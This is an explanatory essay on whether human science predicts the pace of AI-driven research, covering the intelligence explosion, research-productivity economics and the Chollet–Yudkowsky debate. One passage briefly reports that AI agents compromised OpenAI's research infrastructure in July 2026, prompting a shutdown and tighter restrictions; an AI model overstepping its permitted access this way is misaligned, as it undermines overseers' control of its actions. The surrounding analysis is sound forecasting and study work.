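# Is science a good model of how superhuman AI would do research?

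## The comparison between science and superhuman AI research

Forecasters often start from human science when predicting how advanced AI systems would do research. Science already improves itself in one sense, because scientists use what they discover to build better instruments and methods, which lead to further discoveries. Yet science advances at a fairly steady pace, and it takes a growing number of people to keep up that pace. Some forecasters infer that research by AI systems would also advance steadily. Others answer that science moves slowly for reasons specific to humans, which would not apply to an AI.

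In this comparison, "science" means the whole institution, whose members train for years before they contribute anything new and mostly work in narrow specialties. They publish results as papers, which other specialists review, and they depend on funding bodies that choose between projects. Much of their work also depends on instruments, some of which take a decade or more to build. "Superhuman AI research" means research where AI systems at least as good as the best human researchers do most of the work. The field can be anything from pure mathematics to medicine, or AI itself, in which case the systems are working on their own successors.

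### The intelligence explosion and why its pace matters

The idea that machines might design their own successors goes back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

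Good already linked the argument to science in an earlier version (1962), where he suggested teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, with giant strides in medicine every month, and thought that human scientists might have to take a lesser role. The design step is meant to repeat. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes one AI system creating a second and the second creating a third, each better at AI research than the one before. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, a term that also covers mild cases in which the gains soon taper off.

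AI companies are trying to make such research possible. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's AI agents (systems that work through many steps of a task with little human direction) were working 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions.

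That ratio measures running time, not results. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and humans intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, by the company's figures for November, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). This is a lot of automation, but it is still some way from superhuman AI research.

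The speed of such research matters because most of society would not speed up with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, describes a thought experiment that compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In that scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

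*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists further worries about research on AI itself. Capabilities might improve faster than safety research. Each new model might differ so much from the last that society has no chance to learn from systems of intermediate capability. A company's lead of a few months over its rivals might become decisive. A forecaster who expects AI research to keep the pace of science will think there is time to deal with these problems, but one who expects an explosion will want preparations finished before it starts.

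In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Jack Clark reprinted the text in *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and the effect on the pace of progress is hard to predict. There is no past case of fully automated research to study, and human research is the nearest thing with a long record.

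### The form of the inference

The argument from science to AI has four steps:

1. Science improves its own tools, so that discoveries make further discovery easier.
2. The inputs to science, above all the number of researchers, have grown enormously.
3. Progress in science has stayed roughly steady all the same.
4. AI research would likewise improve its own tools and draw on growing inputs, so it will not explode either.

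François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, made this argument in 2017, calling science possibly "the closest system to a recursively self-improving AI that we can observe". Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the limits of human brains and bureaucracies explain science's steady pace. The dispute continues. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), doubts that runaway self-improvement is near, partly because ideas get harder to find as a field advances.

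The second step is true, but the growth it refers to is slow compared with that of AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of the world's research effort at less than 5% a year. It estimates that the research effort of AI systems, once it equalled that of human researchers, would grow at least 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continued, with a factor of ten coming from running models more efficiently and a factor of 2.5 from additional computing hardware. One year of that growth equals roughly eighty years of growth at 4%. The estimate is an extrapolation and covers only thinking, not laboratories or materials. Still, the inputs to science have never grown nearly that fast, so the history of science doesn't show what would happen if they did.

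The third step depends on the period considered. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reports that a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer found that the growth rates of population and the economy had both risen substantially over the past million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. On that timescale, more people produced more technology, which supported more people, and growth sped up. Kremer's evidence concerns population and output rather than science, so it does not contradict the claim that modern science has been steady, but it makes it harder to treat steadiness as a general law of self-improving systems.

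Most of the disagreement, though, is over the fourth step. It follows only if whatever has kept science steady would also act on AI systems, and we can't know that without knowing what has kept science steady.

### Three kinds of cause

For each limit on science, one can ask whether it comes from the problems, the physical world, or human researchers and their institutions.

Some limits on science come from the problems themselves, some from the physical world, and some from human beings. The structure of DNA can be discovered only once, and if researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, later researchers face a harder set, whether or not they are human. A drug trial that must follow patients for five years takes that long however clever the people or machines that designed it. For this sort of reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts smaller gains in drug development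 and particle physics than in mathematics or computer science. Training is a human limit, because every new scientist starts out knowing nothing of the field and spends years catching up, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI system along with everything it has learned.

A thought experiment helps to identify the cause of a delay in the harder cases. Suppose a very different kind of researcher takes over a project but keeps the same laboratory. Any delay that disappears came from the people or how they were organised. If every experiment also finishes instantly, any further delay that disappears came from the physical world, and any remaining difficulty comes from the problem itself.

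Many delays have more than one cause. Drug trials are slow partly because patients take time to respond to treatment, and partly because it takes time to enrol volunteers and get a regulator's approval. An AI could perhaps shorten the paperwork, but it would still have to wait for patients to respond unless it found a way to learn the same thing without the trial.

An AI need not suffer from the human causes of delay, but people can choose to impose them. On July 20, 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The computing power going into reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, fell sharply while teams adapted. So an institution run by people can slow research even when machines do much of the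 work. Unlike the five years of the drug trial, such a limit is one that people could decide to lift.

### The equation for the production of ideas

Quantitative forecasts of AI research borrow an equation from the economics of growth. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how human research produces new technology. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* it reads:

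dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the level of knowledge or technology reached so far, and dA/dt is the rate of progress, the speed at which A rises.
- L is research effort, the amount of research labour at work at one time.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter, which sets how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. If it is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.
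- β (beta) is the difficulty parameter, which sets how quickly further advances get harder as earlier ones are made.

Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that a field gets a hundred times as many researchers while everything else stays the same. The pace rises by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10, so each researcher contributes a tenth of what one did before. If λ were 1, the pace would rise a hundredfold.

The last term contains the difficulty parameter, β. If β were 0, the pace would rise in proportion to A, and a fixed number of researchers could keep knowledge growing exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the last term disappears, and the same researchers add a constant amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If β is above 1, the amount they add each year also shrinks. A fixed workforce therefore cannot sustain exponential growth for any β above 0. Jones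 attributes the exponential growth of technology so far to growth in the number of people, which technology helped bring about.

In human history, technology has increased the number of researchers through food, wealth, births and schooling, which takes generations. With AI, this feedback could be nearly immediate. If AI systems do the research, L is computing power multiplied by how efficiently they use it. If A is that efficiency, every advance adds research labour as soon as someone installs it, and growth accelerates if λ exceeds β, even with a fixed stock of computers. The equation that describes steady progress in science can therefore also describe an explosion in AI, depending on its parameters.

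Forecasters would like to estimate those numbers from the record of human research, but a value measured there mixes the three kinds of cause, and using it for AI assumes that the mix stays the same. A low λ could mean that separate teams keep making the same discovery, which might also happen to AI systems, or that people lose time in meetings. A high β could mean that problems get harder, or it could partly reflect the years each generation spends learning what earlier ones found. Slow experiments have no separate parameter, and in data on human research they would tend to show up as low productivity or as a poor return on extra researchers.

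### Differences that count in either direction

The obvious differences between scientists and AI systems, such as the fact that AI systems can be copied, favour faster progress, but AI systems may also lack things that scientists have. In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Clark judged that the pieces were in place to automate the engineering side of AI development, but left open whether models would become creative enough to replace human researchers in coming up with new research directions.

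In a small experiment that Clark described that summer, researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions gave agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. The people who wrote those papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions. The agents solved the engineering problems, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, citing poorly motivated experiments and the lack of any novel contribution. The agents had settled early on a narrow set of approaches and found it hard to abandon the unpromising ones. If such weaknesses persisted, AI research could go more slowly than the comparison with science suggests, however many agents took part.

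Two papers are a small sample, and evidence from the same months points the other way. OpenAI used an internal version of its Astra model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, several of them important well beyond their own specialties. Clark thought this could be a first sign of creative intuition, or skill at solving very hard problems in directions people had already chosen.

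## Why science needs ever more effort for steady progress

Chollet argues that science needs ever more effort because discoveries in any field get harder to make as the field ages. More researchers and better tools only make up for the rising difficulty, and he expects an AI that researches AI to face the same difficulty. He first made this argument in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), an essay on his website, five years before he called science the closest thing to a self-improving AI.

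Chollet's essay starts from his impressions of progress rather than measurements. He used an estimate that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but he thought libraries of algorithms were only a few times better. He built a small simulation to explain these gaps.

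### A field that runs out of easy discoveries

The simulated field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact between 0 and 100 and needs a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort to spend over a career, and pick the remaining discoveries that add up to the greatest impact. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

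Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially, so even an exponentially growing workforce makes only the same amount of progress each year. He accepted that in real fields a new paradigm opens up new discoveries, as the invention of the transistor did. But he argued that paradigms also come from a finite pool and get harder to find in the same way.

The simulated figures fall, but not exponentially. In an exponential decline, each researcher's impact would be smaller than the last by the same factor, but here the first drop is by a factor of 2.6 and the second by only 1.3. A short calculation, not in Chollet's essay, explains the pattern. Researchers start with the discoveries that offer the most impact per point of effort, then gradually lower the minimum ratio they accept. If impact and effort are spread evenly across discoveries, halving that minimum doubles the total impact but quadruples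 the total effort, so total impact grows with the square root of total effort. This rule predicts impacts of 816, 338 and 259 for the first three researchers, close to the simulated values. It holds until researchers have spent about a third of the effort needed to make every discovery in the pool.

Returns still diminish under the square-root rule, but more gently than Chollet thought. If total effort grew exponentially, total impact would also grow exponentially, at half the rate, until the pool ran low. The simulation supports the claim that discoveries get harder, but it does not explain why progress would be linear.

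### The same rule applied to a self-improving AI

Chollet then imagined an AI that researches AI and rewrites its own code to include whatever it finds. He assumed that each discovery has less impact than the one before, by a constant factor f_i, and that accumulated knowledge speeds up the search for the next one. In his formula, the next discovery takes

ΔT / (f_t × C)

where ΔT is the time the first discovery took, f_t is a speed-up factor and C is the total knowledge so far. Because the impacts shrink by a constant factor, C approaches a ceiling, and so the time per discovery approaches a minimum. From then on each discovery has less impact than the last but takes just as long, and the pace of progress falls towards zero. Only exponentially growing computing resources, Chollet wrote, could keep it steady.

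The formula guarantees this result because it limits how much knowledge can speed up research. Chollet's description in words suggests a stronger feedback, in which each discovery divides the time to the next by a constant factor f_t. The pace (impact per month) would then be multiplied by f_t / f_i with each discovery, so it would rise whenever f_t is larger than f_i. The table compares the two rules using a worked example, which is also an addition to Chollet's essay. The first discovery has an impact of 100 and takes 12 months, each later one has half the impact of the one before (f_i = 2), and f_t is 3. The formula measures knowledge in multiples of the first discovery.

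| Discovery | Impact | Months (Chollet's formula) | Pace (Chollet's formula) | Months (constant speed-up) | Pace (constant speed-up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 8.3 | 12 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 4 | 12.5 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 0.44 | 28.1 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 42.2 |

If the speed-up factor were 1.5 instead of 3, the pace under the second rule would fall by a quarter at each step. Chollet did not measure either of the two numbers that determine the outcome. A constant speed-up also could not continue forever, because it would soon require discoveries that take almost no time.

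In both versions the total impact can never exceed 200, because that is the sum of 100 + 50 + 25 and so on. The AI with the constant speed-up gets there within 18 months, and the fading AI reaches 194 in about 23 months. So we can infer little about how far an AI will get from the fact that its progress must eventually fade. That distance depends on how much there is to discover. Chollet conceded part of this point, noting that enough big discoveries to be made could allow exponential progress at the start.

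His two models also fit together badly. If the simulated impacts (801, 310, 246) replace the AI formula's impacts, which shrink by a constant factor, the pace is about 10% higher at the third discovery than at the second. The pace then levels off under the square-root rule, so the AI would progress steadily on a fixed stock of computers until the pool ran low.

### Bottlenecks and friction

Chollet's 2017 essay relied more on bottlenecks. In the passages Yudkowsky quoted in his reply for MIRI, Chollet pointed out that better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, and that a larger empire has more means to expand. He argued that neither process explodes, because when one part of a system improves, another part starts to hold the system back.

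Chollet called this "exponential friction" in an interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. Even an engine that accelerated in proportion to its own acceleration would reach a top speed because of air resistance. In science, he said, the friction comes from the overhead of communication between researchers, the amount newcomers must learn, and the price of the equipment needed once people have run the easier experiments. Only the last of these clearly comes from the physical world, since the other two depend at least partly on what human researchers are like. Chollet still thought science "a very good way to model" superhuman AI, though he called this an intuition and said he was not trying to prove anything.

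### Falling research productivity

Some fall in output per researcher is obvious without careful measurement. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) calculates that if economic growth had risen in proportion to the 25-fold increase in researchers since 1930, it would have gone from about 2% to about 50% a year. A person who earned $30,000 in 2000 would then have earned $50 million in 2018.

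*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard measurements. Its main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues, defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that a less talented recruit on lower pay counts for less. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while the estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on which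 spending they included, but across the industry it was at least eightfold on every measure they tried.

Farming showed a similar decline. Research on corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while the productivity of that research fell 52-fold. Bloom and colleagues also found a decline across the entire US economy, where research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. The economy-wide figures matter because research could get harder within each field without getting harder overall, if new fields kept replacing exhausted ones.

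These results depend on counting an idea as a percentage improvement. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so in absolute terms each researcher in 2014 was adding over 100,000 times as many transistors as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In their evidence on chips, exponential progress took growing effort, whereas Chollet describes linear progress.

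The equation from growth economics lets us compare how fast difficulty rises. When a technology grows at a steady rate, the difficulty parameter β equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by the growth rate of the technology. If λ is 1, as Bloom and colleagues assumed, their figures give a β of about 0.2 for chips (6.8% divided by 35%) and about 5 for corn (7.8% divided by roughly 1.5%). For the US economy, β is above 1 because research effort grew faster than technology.

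If an AI's research labour rose in step with its own technology, its progress would speed up if that technology became harder to improve at the rate chips did, and slow down if it did so at the rate corn did. Assuming a different λ would not change this result, because the estimate of β would change in proportion. Chips are the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find, but the difficulty rose too slowly to have prevented an explosion if the chips had been doing the research. Estimating β for AI software is a separate and harder task.

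In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses falling research productivity to argue against an intelligence explosion. He argues that an explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, which is implausible if each improvement takes more effort than the last. The data support his premise that returns diminish, but his conclusion also requires them to diminish faster than the growing supply of AI researchers can offset. The figures for chips and corn support opposite answers on whether they do.

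More recent work casts doubt on whether ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. The number of patents per unit of research spending rose, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth held fairly steady, but the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can divide one invention into several patents, but the steady link to productivity growth suggests that they did not become worthless.

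*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, also found that research had become more effective at raising productivity. But the gains didn't last as long, apparently because rivals' inventions made them obsolete sooner. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

The dispute affects what to expect from large numbers of AI researchers. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains that if lower gains per researcher are the main constraint on growth, adding many more researchers is the right remedy. If Fort and colleagues are right, the constraint lies partly in how the economy turns ideas into growth, and AI researchers alone would not remove it. This constraint would limit AI's effect on the economy more than its effect on AI research, because a company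 can use an improvement in its own next model without having to sell it first.

### Prizewinning discoveries and disruptive papers

Economic measures capture what science is worth to producers, which may differ from how much it adds to understanding. In 2018 Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen tried to measure science's contribution to understanding by asking scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries. Respondents saw two discoveries from their own field and picked the more important one, as Clancy explains in *Science is getting harder*. Collison and Nielsen used the answers to calculate how likely a discovery from each decade was to be picked.

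In physics, 93 researchers from leading departments compared 1,370 pairs of discoveries, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*. They rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s highest and those from the 1970s and 1980s lower. The comparison stopped at the 1980s because, at the time of the survey, the Nobel committee had honoured only three physics discoveries made since 1990. According to Clancy, about 90% of awards before the 1970s went to work published in the previous twenty years, compared with roughly half by 2015.

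In his interview, Chollet said this work showed a flat line in every discipline, which does not match the golden age that the physicists saw. The survey could not have detected an explosion in the number of great discoveries, because the committee awards one physics prize a year however many there are, and the survey compares only the quality of the winners. Older discoveries have also had longer to prove their importance. Still, with far more physicists at work, one might expect the best discoveries of recent decades to be at least as good as those of the 1920s, and the judges did not think they were.

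Citations offer a way to examine millions of papers instead of a few hundred winners. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, a preprint of a paper that appeared in *Nature* in 2023, asked whether papers replace earlier work or build on it. Their measure, the CD index, counts the papers published in the five years after a given one:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

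- F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

A value near 1 means that later researchers cite the new work and ignore what came before it. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Kohn, like Watson and Crick, won a Nobel Prize, but his 1965 paper with Sham on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22 because it made earlier theorems more useful. Between 1945 and 2010, the average in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 to 0. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed almost constant while the total number of papers rose sharply, which resembles Chollet's picture of steady output from growing effort.

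In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) blamed the fall on faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. An error in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from the published charts. When Holst and colleagues removed papers with a score of 1, the decline among papers almost vanished. They also looked up 100 papers listed as having no references and found that 93 did have them. They think the falling average mostly reflects better record-keeping.

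Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that about a fifth of the critics' dataset was not research. It included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several children's books. After leaving out every item without references, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they statistically controlled for such items in their original data, the disruptiveness index fell by 0.082, roughly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. This decline is real but far smaller than the raw averages suggested.

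*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 105 studies and finds that most report a decline in disruptiveness, including some based on text, company data or product designs rather than citations. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its authors, so it isn't an independent assessment. One study that disagrees, by Petersen and colleagues, found that the trend between 1995 and 2015 was "at the level of noise" after statistical controls. Even if the decline were certain, it would not show that science had slowed, since work that builds on earlier results, like Kohn and Sham's, can matter as much as work that replaces them.

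### Yudkowsky's explanations for the slowdown

Yudkowsky accepts that recent scientific progress has been roughly steady, but disagrees with Chollet about the cause. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and sorted the possible reasons by how well they reflect on humanity. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but held that scientific progress has been accelerating rather than steady, because scientists use its results to make more progress.

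The most charitable explanation is that problems get harder while fields add scientists just fast enough to compensate. Yudkowsky found this plausible for a company such as Intel, which plans its progress years ahead, but hard to believe of science in general. Fields take whatever funding they can win in political contests, and no obvious mechanism matches that funding to the difficulty of the problems.

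A somewhat less charitable reason is that important discoveries depend on earlier ones, so they must come in sequence. Once the best people are working on the most promising questions, extra scientists have little to do. Yudkowsky noted that if either explanation is right, AI systems that spread onto more hardware would not scale much better than human scientists do.

His uncharitable explanations would not apply to an AI in the same way:

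- Established scientists may resist new ideas until they retire, as the physicist Max Planck suggested, so that progress has to wait for a new generation.
- An organisation may have room for only a few people whom others treat as important, which discourages everyone else from attempting anything ambitious. Yudkowsky devised this theory to explain why a ten-person startup can seem as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand, and admitted that the mechanism was not especially plausible.
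- Universities may know how to produce PhDs and papers but not how to produce good scientists, who learn their craft from a few rare mentors.
- Funding bodies and bureaucracies may direct talented people to unimportant problems, or discard useful contributions.

Yudkowsky thought explanations of this kind were the most plausible, though he admitted that the sociology of science was not his field. He offered little data to support them. His best-known illustration, a chess match between Garry Kasparov and thousands of opponents, is about communication rather than the difficulty of problems.

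His 2017 reply attacked Chollet's general claim that bottlenecks prevent self-improving systems from growing exponentially. He pointed out that world GDP has grown exponentially for a long time because people find ways around shortages, and that the economy did not stop in the year 1200, when it might have run out of wheat. This refutes the claim as Chollet stated it, but it does not show what a fixed workforce could achieve, since the population grew along with the economy.

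Yudkowsky's second example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without records of human games, and far surpassed human players. Centuries of slow human progress at Go did not show how fast a machine could improve. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can simulate each game and immediately determine the winner, while most scientific questions can't be simulated or checked that way.

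Yudkowsky also accused Chollet of reasoning "precedented, therefore harmless". He parodied this as arguing that a supernova would be manageable because people already live with hydrogen bombs, which also release energy by fusion. He replied that civilisation may already improve its own tools, but some feedback loops run much faster than others.

His 2013 paper illustrates the difference with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he did not offer the example as an argument. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the total doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. With the same multiplication factor but no need for the delayed neutrons, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, an AI that gained no more from each discovery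 than human science does could still progress far faster if its feedback came sooner.

### Exhausted problems or a failing institution

Measurements of research productivity can't settle this dispute, because they show the ratio of output to effort but not why it falls. Suppose effort rises 18-fold while a technology keeps improving at the same rate. Each further improvement may need 18 times as much work, which an AI would also have to do. Or the problems may be no harder than before, and researchers may lose 17 of every 18 hours to grant applications, duplicated projects and years of preparation. The data on effort and growth would be the same in both cases, but in the second an AI would avoid most of the added effort.

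In his interview, Chollet suggested that the resources going into science adjust to keep progress linear, because the scientific community expects linear progress. If investment falls, easier discoveries remain unmade until somebody steps in. This is a possible answer to Yudkowsky's question about what keeps effort in balance with difficulty, but it weakens the comparison with AI. An AI company that put every gain into further research would not be bound by what scientists consider normal progress.

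Comparing fields is one way to separate the causes. Park and colleagues argued in 2021 that fields would be unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at the same time, so similar declines in disruptiveness across fields suggest a common cause in how people do science. They found that researchers increasingly cite older papers, their own papers and a narrower range of work, and that these habits correlate with lower disruptiveness. The argument is weaker if Holst and colleagues are even partly right, because better citation records would also lower the disruptiveness index in every field.

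Young fields provide evidence against a general failure of scientific institutions. The inventory by Wu and colleagues lists studies that found rising disruptiveness in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI research. Researchers in these fields worked under much the same system of journals and grants as everyone else, so a general failure should have affected them too. However, a young field also has less for newcomers to learn and fewer established figures to resist change, so its rising disruptiveness doesn't prove that a fresh supply of problems was the cause.

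Sudden changes in the rules are more informative, because the problems stay the same while the institution changes. Boot and Vladimirov studied a change in US patent law that took effect in 2000 and found that the share of non-disruptive patents rose substantially afterward. So at least some of the measured decline comes from the rules inventors work under, though a patent law affects what firms choose to patent as well as what they discover.

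AI systems now make a more direct test possible, since they can work on the same problems without human careers or institutions. OpenAI's Astra model has reached ten results that people had tried and failed to reach, but we can't tell from these how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Finding out would require giving AI systems a field with a long human record, such as the search for faster algorithms for a standard task, and measuring how much computing each further advance took. If the computing needed per advance rose as steeply as human effort had, the difficulty would lie mainly in the problems, while a much gentler rise would point to the researchers and their institutions.

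## The cost of communication between researchers

Researchers spend much of their effort telling each other what they have found, and Chollet counts this overhead among the frictions that keep scientific progress steady. Whether an AI would have the same overhead depends on why communication takes people so much effort.

Speech and writing carry only a small part of what a person has worked out. A chemist who has spent a year on a reaction can state her result in a minute, but passing on her sense of which variations are hopeless and which odd readings to ignore would take far longer. A colleague who needs that knowledge must rebuild much of it himself. Yudkowsky compares people to computer processors joined by a slow connection. When one processor can't send its whole internal state, the other has to use computing power to reconstruct it.

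### Pairs, hierarchies and papers

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each person can pair with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 10,000 form 49,995,000. Going from 10 researchers to 10,000 multiplies the number of people by a thousand and the number of pairs by over a million.

Suppose each pair of researchers needed one hour a year to keep up with each other's work. Each researcher would spend nine hours a year in the group of ten and 99 hours, or about two and a half working weeks, in the group of 100. In the group of 10,000, each would need 9,999 hours, more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

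Large organisations avoid most of these conversations through hierarchy. If every manager oversees ten people, 10,000 researchers need 1,111 managers but only 11,110 links between people. The organisation has to pay those managers, and detail is lost as findings pass through them. A finding may have to go through seven managers to reach a researcher in a distant branch, which means eight tellings. If each telling kept 90% of what mattered, only 43% would arrive.

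Publication avoids the chain of managers, since an author writes a paper once for everybody. But each reader still has to spend time reading it. If 10,000 researchers each published one paper a year, reading all of each other's papers would take almost 100 million readings. So researchers read only a small selection, and sometimes miss a result they need. Papers also tend to leave out failed attempts, which other people may then repeat.

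Chollet argued that such costs affect minds as well as groups, because a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, asked why the same argument wouldn't prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. His objection shows that coordination costs don't necessarily cancel the gains from a larger system. However, the parts of a brain are much better connected than the members of a research field.

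### Kasparov versus the World

Yudkowsky's example of poor communication is a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov, the world's best player, and a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

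The World Team played far better than its best individual members could have, so pooling their ideas clearly helped. Yet its thousands of players still lost to one person. Yudkowsky attributes the loss partly to the limits of speech. A player who had analysed a position could not copy that state of mind to a hundred others, have each of them explore a different variation, and then merge what they found. The weaker players also could not copy the skills of the stronger ones.

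Yudkowsky later added a correction saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World Team's forum during the game, while the team had no access to his thoughts. He wrote that this weakens the evidence "substantially". Kasparov could use his opponents' analysis as well as his own, so the game was not really one brain against thousands. Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to Chollet uses the match again without mentioning the forum.

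Even if Kasparov had never looked at the forum, the match could not show how much of the result was due to poor communication and how much to lack of skill. Most of the voters were much weaker players than he was, and in a majority vote a beginner's vote counts as much as a master's. A fairer test would set Kasparov against 5,000 players as good as he is, which is impossible to arrange with people but would be easy with copies of a chess program.

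### Large and small teams

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used the same kind of disruption index as Park and colleagues. The index is high when later work cites a paper without citing that paper's references.

In a 2017 preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans found that disruptiveness fell steadily as teams grew. From one member to fifty, it fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared the same scientists' work in teams of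 different sizes.

They found that larger teams combined ideas from distant fields more often, but only up to eight or ten members. Beyond that size, such combinations became rarer. They suggested that an unusual combination is more likely to be published when a few people already know both fields than when the knowledge is spread across many. Their other explanations have little to do with communication, such as that large teams need a steady stream of funding and may avoid risks to their reputation. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans concluded that funders should back many small and largely disconnected efforts.

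Later work has cast doubt on the main result. Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, controlled for the growing number of citations and found that disruptiveness rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of 2 and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran the analysis under many plausible sets of assumptions. They found that large teams were consistently less disruptive, but the difference was so small that they questioned whether it matters in practice.

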